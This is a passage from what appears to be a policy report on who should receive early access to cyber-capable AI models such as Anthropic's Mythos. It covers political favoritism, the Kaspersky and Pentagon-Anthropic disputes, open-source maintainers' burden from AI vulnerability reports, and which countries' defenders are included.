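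The better-placed agencies are also busy using AI and advising on it. CISA, which also got access late, has reportedly been scanning government code with Mythos (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). British pilot projects have used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the NCSC is also helping to plan the response to incidents involving AI agents, but assigns it no role in deciding which companies may use a model.

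CERTs would need new powers and more staff to choose who gets early access. When Britain designed its earlier national team, officials listed 47 things it could do and gave priority to only four. A team that had to judge thousands of applications would have less time for emergencies, which AI is likely to make more common. A CERT outside the United States would also need Anthropic's agreement, because it can't make the company admit anyone. A team still negotiating for its own access would be in a weak position to overrule the company.

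CERTs could more easily vouch for applicants. A national team could confirm that a hospital is genuine, has someone who responds to warnings, and has handled secret information properly. That would take little time and, like an ISAC's recommendation, would mostly help small organizations. The developers would still have to decide how much to trust each team. A recommendation from Japan's independent center might deserve more weight than one from Colombia's team, which in 2015 was in the defense ministry alongside the military's cyber command and the cyber police.

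## Political exclusion and favoritism

A selecting body may reject an applicant because the applicant is dangerous, or because officials dislike its country or politics. It may also give the place to a friend and leave an equally good applicant waiting. These decisions could look the same, so outsiders have to examine the reasons for them and how the body treated similar organizations.

An organization can pose a security risk through its conduct, such as leaking secrets, or through its exposure to a government that could force or trick it into doing harm. The selecting body can fairly refuse a company for exposure if it treats every company under a similar law the same way. Officials discriminate by nationality when they assume that any company from a disliked country is dangerous, without checking what its government can demand. Political exclusion punishes an organization for something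 unrelated to security, such as criticizing a president. Favoritism is the hardest to spot, because the favored company may be well qualified and its rivals may only get access later rather than be refused.

### Kaspersky in the United States

Governments have argued about the Russian security company Kaspersky since 2017. Antivirus software would be useful to a spy because it can read almost any file on a computer, send suspicious ones back to its maker and install frequent updates.

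In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting US homeland security secretary, gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to begin removing Kaspersky's products. The department's published reasons mostly concerned the company's exposure to Russian government pressure and interference, rather than its conduct. Russian law lets intelligence agencies compel companies to help them, and the department feared that Russia could exploit the software with or without Kaspersky's cooperation. The department also alleged ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, which is closer to a claim about conduct, but it did not publicly identify any federal computer breached through the software. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy and said Russia's interception rules applied to communications providers, not to it.

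The most serious claim about Kaspersky's conduct came in October 2017, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen NSA files from a worker's home computer after finding them through Kaspersky's software. The New York Times added that Israeli spies had discovered this from inside Kaspersky's network. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. Kaspersky gave a different account, and outsiders had no way to tell which was right. The company said its software had flagged NSA hacking tools as malware, as antivirus software should, and that its chief executive had ordered staff to delete the company's copy. It also said that other malware on the computer could have let someone else in.

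That December, Congress banned Kaspersky's products from all federal systems by name. Kaspersky sued, arguing that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company in November 2018. The court saw the ban as a precaution to protect government computers rather than a punishment, so Congress didn't have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

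This reasoning works well when a government is choosing its own software. In June 2024 the Commerce Department went much further and banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and other security software to anyone in the United States. Its main reason was again the company's exposure to the Russian government. The department separately put three Kaspersky companies on an export blacklist, accusing them of actual cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities, but it published almost no detail to support the accusation.

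Kaspersky blamed the political climate and "theoretical concerns". It had moved much of its customers' data to Switzerland, let outsiders inspect its source code, and offered to have a third party check its products. Inspections can't fully solve the problem, because a harmful update could arrive after an inspection. The exposure argument was probably sound, but it left Kaspersky with almost no way to clear itself.

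### Germany's warning and how officials wrote it

On March 15, 2022, less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It warned that a Russian company could carry out attacks itself, that the state could force it to, or that spies could misuse its systems without its knowledge. The BSI's public case also rested on exposure to such risks, since it did not claim to have found a flaw in the software or an attack that had used it.

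Kaspersky called the warning political and challenged it in court. German law let the BSI warn about security gaps, so the judges had to decide whether distrust of a company could count as one. In a fast-track ruling on April 1, the administrative court in Cologne decided that it could, reasoning that antivirus software has such deep access that it is a security gap whenever people don't trust its maker. A higher court upheld the warning four weeks later. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up Kaspersky's complaint because the company hadn't yet used its other legal options.

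That August, the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine Der Spiegel reported on about 370 pages of internal documents released under Germany's freedom-of-information law. The BSI had coordinated the warning closely with the interior ministry and had given Kaspersky only hours to respond. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law who reviewed the documents, concluded that the agency had started from the result it wanted and then looked for arguments. The risk may still have been real, but readers could not tell from the warning how officials had reached their conclusion.

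### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used a similar argument about trust against Anthropic, an American company. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025 the Department of War (the Pentagon) asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

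On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that the company was essential to it. Anthropic refused publicly. On February 27, President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

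Hegseth's ban would have crippled Project Glasswing if it had survived. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so they would have had to choose between those contracts and early access to Mythos Preview. Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, blocked the ban on March 26, 12 days before Anthropic announced the program. The government later conceded that no statute had authorized the ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War.

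Hegseth's formal designation of March 3 was narrower, keeping Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that its terms would give it a veto over what the military did. He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

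Michael pointed in particular to an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. The incident made Michael doubt that the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports linked the incident to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

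The department's concern is reasonable, because commanders who plan an operation around a model need to know that it will do what they ask. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that courts may review national security claims and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he thought judges should give more weight to what the military must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on. His argument would justify switching suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help the department do, but it doesn't explain why Trump also told unrelated civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

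### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to file two cases. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

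Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and permanently barred the government from enforcing the measures before her, CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it had offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the military had installed it. Lin also found the timing suspicious. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first threatened the label after the disagreement had become public. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

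A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court emphasized that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that this had stopped government users more than once. Lin had treated the only such incident before her as minor. It involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

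The two courts also applied different definitions of a supply chain risk. The statute Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one the appeals court applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Congress passed that broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in December 2018, weeks after the same appeals court had ruled against Kaspersky.

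According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She objected that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce its own terms could become a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears the government could now use the law to force terms on suppliers.

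The majority also used an argument that had counted against Kaspersky. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. Lin had noted that the department and its cloud providers test each version before using it. This testing makes tampering harder to hide, though testers could miss something in a system this complex.

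The courts' different conclusions about the statutes can both be right, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower definition. The courts disagree much more sharply on free speech. The appeals court decided that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years before anyone punished it, which supports that finding. But the refusal doesn't easily explain Trump's insults or a ban on all business with military contractors, neither of which the appeals court was reviewing.

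The appeals court majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision lets the government punish US companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive branch (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

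### How the dispute affects trust in later decisions

The same officials and agencies keep making decisions about Anthropic's models. The NSA, which decides which frontier models are covered, is part of the Department of War. Trump signed the order on covered models on June 2, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation on June 3, and the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came on June 12.

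Nobody has published evidence that those controls were a punishment. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that they may have been legitimate and that another president might have imposed similar ones, but it sees little reason to give this administration the benefit of the doubt. The weak technical grounds for the controls make suspicion more reasonable. However, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had reached a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its own. Officials would have had no reason to do that if they had only wanted to hurt Anthropic.

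The dispute may also have hurt federal cyber defenders. In early March, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, told staff to block the department's employees from Anthropic's tools. The Treasury, which now manages Gold Eagle, also dropped Anthropic's models that month. Lin's March order suspended Trump's ban, but the White House stayed silent in June while agencies sought access, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The ban is a plausible explanation for CISA's late access to Mythos Preview, but no public document shows that it caused the delay.

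Meanwhile, other officials were working with Anthropic. White House staff discussed Mythos with Amodei on April 17, and news reports around that time said the NSA and NASA had begun using it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) called this an "awkward needle to thread", since government lawyers were still defending the designation in May. The cooperation undermines the idea that officials truly feared sabotage and shows that the government was not trying to shut Anthropic out of everything.

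### Fear of favoritism

The essay in Just Security argues that favoritism follows naturally from how this administration governs. It borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state that controls a point everyone has to pass through, such as a payment network, can decide who gets through. The essay argues that the administration uses such points to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules", and that early access to AI models could become another.

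The essay gives the example of a 2025 offer to give universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted new obligations. The comparison supports a suspicion about motives, but it doesn't show whether officials have chosen any particular cyber defender for political reasons.

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Both committees have to defend against cyberattacks, such as the 2016 hack in which Russians stole the Democrats' emails. With early access, the Republicans could fix their systems while the Democrats' systems stayed exposed. The think tank also imagines a president holding back one developer's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

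Some supporters of the order share part of this concern. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout, a scholar at a law and economics research center, praised the order for keeping review voluntary. But he warned that classified tests could grow into a system that favors established companies and gives future administrations leverage over developers. Officials might use that leverage, for example, to demand changes to lawful content.

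| Allegation | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The government punished a developer for its speech | Lin found that it had; the D.C. Circuit found that the designation it reviewed had another cause |
| The June export controls were also a punishment | None directly; the technical grounds were weak |
| Officials influenced who got GPT-5.6 | Strong, including a memo by OpenAI's chief executive |
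| Officials gave early access to political allies | No known case, but the names are mostly secret |
| Officials refused early access to a political opponent | No known case |

The administration responds that developers alone decide who gets access and when, but this fits poorly with what OpenAI told its staff about GPT-5.6. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers argued that the department would have found the same risk if the company had refused the contract term quietly, and the D.C. Circuit largely agreed.

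### Could developers do the same?

Developers could also favor their political allies, and might face fewer legal obstacles than the government would. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for their views, but it doesn't restrict private companies. Anthropic or OpenAI could turn down a party committee or an advocacy group without giving a reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI have political interests of their own. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given millions to a committee that backs Trump. Anthropic treats organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers with more caution. That could be a sensible safeguard, since such customers may want to attack systems as well as defend them. But Anthropic has had a public fight with the Pentagon, so a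 defense contractor it rejects could reasonably wonder whether the decision was political.

No public evidence shows that either developer has chosen cyber defenders based on their politics. An applicant that one developer treats unfairly can try the other, while a government veto could deny it access to both. Political abuse by a government is therefore more dangerous, even if it would be easier for a developer.

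### What would reveal it

Dated records would help most. Michael's memo is dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Lin could see that sequence because the government had to give the court its file. Records released under Germany's freedom-of-information law similarly showed how the BSI prepared its warning. A selecting body should therefore write down its reasons before it decides, note whether they concern conduct or exposure, and keep its drafts. Freedom-of-information laws don't cover Anthropic or OpenAI, so the companies would have to give an outside auditor access to their files.

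The person who assesses the risk from an applicant should not also be negotiating with it. The Pentagon's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk from Anthropic, but Michael made the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. Similarly, a developer's sales staff should not help judge whether a customer's rival is safe to admit.

Selecting bodies should also have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. An applicant that officials don't trust with a model could perhaps still receive scan results and patches. Lin's statute requires the secretary to discuss such alternatives with congressional committees, but Hegseth sent them six identical letters that described none. This requirement would therefore help only if someone checked the explanations.

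The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure when the government restricts a model. For early access, disclosure could include the names of most admitted organizations after a delay, their financial ties to the developer, and their owners' political donations. An auditor could then compare admitted organizations with similar ones that the selecting body refused or left waiting.

Statistics alone would reveal only blatant favoritism while the groups are small. Suppose that half of all equally qualified applicants had donated to the president's party, and officials picked 20 of them at random. They would have about a 25% chance of picking 12 or more donors, so a list with 12 wouldn't prove favoritism. The chance of picking 15 or more would be only about 2%, which would justify an investigation. If officials gave one or two places to friends, an auditor would have to find evidence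 of it in the files.

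## Who speaks for open-source software

Many open-source projects have nobody who can fill in an application and sign a contract for the project, as a manager at a hospital or security vendor can. A flaw in their code can affect thousands of companies, yet all the work may be done by one or two volunteers with no company or lawyer. A selecting body can check a volunteer's passport, but it can't easily tell who has the authority to accept terms for the whole project, or who would be responsible if a co-maintainer in another country misused the model.

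Even a well-organized project can be hard to fit into an application form. curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Under the project's rules, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has the final say, volunteers can merge changes, and a private firm owns the main server. Stenberg personally signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview, while another maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled curl in a free Anthropic scanning service in October. Their decisions affect far more people than curl's direct users. The programming language PHP adopted curl's library as its default for transferring data, and PHP runs roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026).

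### Who could represent maintainers

| Candidate | Who controls it | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | A board on which the largest corporate members have seats | Mostly companies |
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) | Its own governing board, within the Linux Foundation | Member companies and grants |
| Alpha-Omega | The Linux Foundation, as a fund for security work | Grants from technology companies |
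| Apache and Python foundations | Boards that their members, mostly individuals, elect | Sponsors and donors |
| Linux distributors | Companies such as Red Hat, or volunteers | Customers or donors |
| Maintainers | Themselves | Often nobody |

The Linux Foundation is the obvious candidate to speak for open-source software, and it was the only open-source organization among Glasswing's named launch partners. It has staff who can vet people and sign terms. It also houses OpenSSF, which InfoQ (2026) describes as working on security standards, best practices and tools. But most of its money comes from companies that use open-source code. These companies and the code's maintainers both want flaws fixed, but a company may press for a quick fix from a volunteer who would like fewer demands or some pay.

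The Apache and Python foundations are closer to the people who write the code, but each covers only part of open source, and no elected body represents maintainers as a whole.

Linux distributors package thousands of programs into a complete operating system, so they know a lot about which packages people install. They also already get a kind of early access. Projects send finished fixes to a private mailing list before publishing them, so that distributors can test the updates and have them ready. But distributors join the process only after someone has written a fix, and they can't sign a contract for the person who wrote it.

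### Companies on several sides at once

The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in open-source security grants, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage. Techzine lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI among the funders. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so the list covers five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI run access programs, and the other three are Glasswing partners. If the Linux Foundation asks Anthropic to admit more maintainers, it is asking one donor for places that its other donors may also want.

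Foundations may overlook projects their donors don't use, which is probably a bigger danger than deliberate favoritism. A cloud company will tell a foundation about the libraries in its data centers, but perhaps nobody will mention the one in a rural hospital's aging records system. Foundations could reduce this problem by publishing lists of the projects they nominate and letting maintainers elect some of the people who make the nominations.

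### What the developers have given

When Glasswing began, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Zemlin (2026), the Linux Foundation's chief executive, wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that the project would give maintainers the tools for free. In June, Anthropic named maintainers of critical open-source software among its priorities for later expansion.

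In August Anthropic launched the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in Claude credits to organizations that help maintainers. These organizations can use the credits to patch flaws in widely used projects, to automate scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, or to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and to share details of the first recipients within weeks, but it does not appear to have named any.

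OpenAI committed $10 million in credits in April, and the first four recipients it named were security firms. One of them, Trail of Bits, also works on Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-backed effort to help maintainers confirm and fix flaws. Trail of Bits (2026) listed 37 code changes from its engineers' first week that projects had merged and 27 that were still waiting. Merged changes are a better measure of help than credits, because they show that somebody finished the work.

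Credits don't pay for a maintainer's time, and PHP's experience suggests that projects often lack that time. On October 21 the PHP project fixed two critical vulnerabilities that could let attackers run code on servers. According to OpenSSF, follow-up work from a 2024 audit funded by a German government agency turned up early signs of the problem behind one of them. Developers then had to make difficult choices to avoid breaking existing software, and the project relied on paid engineers for that work. OpenSSF raises money for this kind of work, so it has an interest in emphasizing the need for paid engineers, but a model subscription alone would not have replaced them.

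### What Akrites does

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on June 25 to coordinate fixes for flaws that AI finds in critical open-source code. The founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI and six of Glasswing's launch partners. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, is the only open-source foundation among them.

Akrites runs a shared response team that will check each finding, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before disclosing anything, according to a post by the team's director on the oss-security mailing list (Perron, 2026). Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief security architect, is in charge of the technology. Members must lend one to 10 engineers and pay fees in three tiers, each with different benefits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026). If the benefits include earlier notice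 of flaws, Akrites will have to decide who comes first, as the AI developers do.

By August, Robinson had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. He expected the platform, which builds on the VINCE system behind Gold Eagle, to start taking automated reports in September. Akrites' founders promised in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, to measure success by how many patches reach running systems. Akrites does not appear to have published that figure, a count of the flaws it has fixed, or confirmation that the platform opened on time.

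Some developers distrust Akrites. A critic on the same mailing list had heard that it would take over any project that didn't fix its software "fast enough". He complained that volunteers had gone 20 years without financial support and that others would now fix their code without them. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that it would act as "maintainer of last resort" only for critical packages with no active maintainer.

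Another participant, Sebastian Pipping, asked how many weeks without a fix would make a maintainer inactive. Greg KH (2026), a senior Linux developer, suggested that an article by Alpha-Omega might explain the method, but that was not an official answer. The definition matters because declaring a volunteer inactive would let Akrites publish its own version of their software. Akrites should publish the threshold and give maintainers time to object.

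### How many reports maintainers receive

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November:

| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
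| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Some of those flaws had been reported recently, and Anthropic may not know about every fix.

Many more reports could follow. By November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the full total with the 217 fixes in Anthropic's separate public ledger and called the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. It is more worrying that VulnCheck found duplicates in the ledger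 had risen from 2 to 1,670 in under two months. This suggests several parties are now finding the same flaws, although Anthropic may also have updated its records in bulk.

Maintainers describe the same problem. In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the Linux project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to get about nine security reports and inquiries a month and now gets roughly 70. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) also quotes the security chief of Chainguard, who said banks with frontier models had found flaws they were "not equipped to fix". Giving a bank early access can therefore create work for volunteers who have no access themselves.

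In January, Stenberg ended curl's paid rewards for bug reports because of a flood of poor AI-generated ones, but he later came to see the value of AI tools. He signed the contract for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but weeks passed, and he was eventually offered a scan run by someone else. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reported that the model had found just one vulnerability in curl. He called the hype around Mythos "primarily marketing" in a passage that bubbles.town reposted.

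In November Anthropic's free scanning service, OSS Scanner, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one report was completely wrong and suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it described. Eleven bugs were still unfixed when he wrote, and he was considering leaving the service if the findings stayed this trivial. curl has been scrutinized far more than most projects, so a scan of a neglected library might well find more serious flaws, but that library would have fewer people to fix them.

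Maintainers may soon have less time to fix flaws, too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that from January 2027 Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, after which technical details could become public. If the report is right, understaffed projects will be under the most pressure.

### Giving access through foundations

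An AI developer could cover hundreds of projects through one contract with a foundation. The foundation's staff could vet each maintainer once on behalf of all AI developers, and could vouch for someone who has written good code under a pseudonym for ten years. The foundation could also accept legal responsibilities that no volunteer would want.

The Linux Foundation's place in Glasswing did not get Stenberg quick access, even though he maintains curl, one of the best-known open-source projects. An obscure project would probably have waited longer. Foundations are therefore better suited to handling the paperwork than to deciding alone who gets access. A maintainer turned down by one foundation should be able to apply to another or directly to the AI developer.

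### Ranking projects by what depends on them

A selecting body could instead rank projects by how much other software uses them, so that maintainers wouldn't need contacts at a foundation. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* already partly works this way. Anthropic considers usage statistics, the number of people who have starred or copied a project, and OpenSSF's criticality score, a formula that estimates a project's importance. It then makes a "holistic determination" rather than relying on the numbers alone.

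A pure ranking could leave gaps. Suppose an AI developer has 1,000 early-access places and gives them to the libraries that the most other packages list as a direct dependency.

| Hypothetical library | Packages that list it | Rank | What a serious flaw could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors text on programmers' screens | 40,000 | 300 | Some programmers' laptops |
| Reads dates in security certificates | 4 | 90,000 | Millions of servers and medical devices |

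The text-coloring library gets a place instead of the date library, which has one maintainer and hasn't changed in six years. One of the four packages that list the date library is a programming language that runs on millions of servers, but the ranking counts that language only once. Device makers have also copied the library's code into their products without listing it, so the ranking doesn't count them.

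Counting indirect dependencies would fix part of this, because it would include the servers' software, but it would miss the copies inside medical devices. Adding signs of activity, such as the number of contributors or recent changes, could make the ranking worse, since a vital library with one tired maintainer would rank low. It would be better to use the ranking to find projects that foundations have overlooked, and to reserve some places for libraries that distributors and device makers nominate.

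A highly ranked project may also be unable to use what it receives. Anthropic designed OSS Scanner for projects "already able to keep up" with confirmed serious reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human review had become a bottleneck, so projects that join get reports nobody has checked. Unchecked reports suit a project with several security experts much better than one run by a volunteer with a day job.

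### Sending patches instead of models

The hypothetical volunteer whose library is embedded in thousands of products would probably gain more from one confirmed report with a tested patch than from a model that could find 45 more problems. Sending volunteers a fix for their own code doesn't require checking their passports, and the right recipient is whoever can merge it.

But maintainers still have to review patches. Stenberg found that some of OSS Scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but that fixing a flaw more often took human effort. Maintainers also depend on whoever has the model to decide which projects to scan and when. With direct access, maintainers could check a new release before publishing it, or ask the model why it flagged a piece of code as dangerous.

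Small projects should probably get tested patches and paid help reviewing them by default, with direct access for maintainers who ask for it and can use it. When selecting bodies admit banks and other large users of open-source code, they should require any company that uses early access to scan a volunteer's library to check for duplicate reports and send a tested fix, or pay someone to write one.

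## Which countries' defenders are included

People in dozens of countries maintain and use the same open-source code, but their chances of early access to a model that can check it depend heavily on where they live. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, technology companies faced a similar choice about whose networks to defend and who would pay.

### What companies did for Ukraine

Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft spotted new data-wiping malware on Ukrainian networks. It warned the government in Kyiv and within three hours had updated its antivirus software to detect it. The New York Times reported that the White House then asked Microsoft to send the details to Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries. Microsoft also helped Ukrainian ministries move data to its cloud, which Ukrainian law had forbidden until about a week before the invasion. By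 November 2022, Microsoft had committed more than $400 million in free technology and support.

Amazon staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London on the day Russia invaded to discuss which government records to save. The company sent suitcase-sized storage devices in through Poland and had copied more than 10 million gigabytes of data to its cloud for free by the end of the year. Google gave more than 150 Ukrainian websites free protection against floods of junk traffic. Greg Rattray, a former security chief at JPMorgan Chase, organized security companies into the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative. Its volunteers took requests from Ukrainian agencies and matched them with donated software, threat information and expert help.

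It is hard to say how much this help achieved. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a 2022 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman found that hacking had done little for Russia's military campaign. He attributed this to exceptional defense by Ukraine and its partners, but also to Russia's limited cyber capacity and the weakness of its other institutions. The help didn't stop every attack. In December 2023, hackers knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers.

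### Starlink and the Israeli unit

SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept much of Ukraine's army connected, with SpaceX, the United States, Poland and other donors sharing the cost. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused to switch it on, and later said that doing so would have made the company "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Musk may have been right about the risk of escalation, but one executive had made a military decision for a country defending itself against an invasion. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine.

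In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported that Unit 8200, a signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's review found evidence for parts of the report. The company kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel, so it could stop supporting surveillance without leaving its customer undefended. An AI developer would find it much harder to separate the two, because a model that finds flaws for defenders to repair can also find flaws for spies to exploit.

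### Should companies take sides?

The case for the companies' choice in Ukraine is strong. No international body could have blocked new malware within three hours, and only Microsoft could update its software. Russia was also clearly the aggressor. Ukraine's elected government asked for help, and 141 countries condemned the invasion at the United Nations within a week.

But nobody had given the companies a mandate, and they did much less for countries that got less attention. In April 2022 a criminal gang crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies, and the president soon declared a national emergency. Costa Rica got foreign help too, including $25 million from the United States the following year, but no corporate effort on Ukraine's scale. The war justifies part of that difference. Companies that help can also become targets. A Russian diplomat warned at the UN in October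 2022 that commercial satellites used to help Ukraine could be legitimate targets for retaliation. A country that depends on donated services can also lose them when a company's budget or its owner's opinion changes.

When developers choose which countries' defenders get early access, there is usually no single aggressor to defend against. Criminals attack hospitals in rich and poor countries alike, so a developer that favors one country's hospitals needs some other reason for doing so.

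### Where the Glasswing partners are

All 11 launch partners that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States. Most of the 40 or so early participants were American, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

The June expansion covered more than 15 countries. Anthropic didn't name them, but Business Today (2026) repeated a Financial Times list of 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, and Ukraine isn't on the list.

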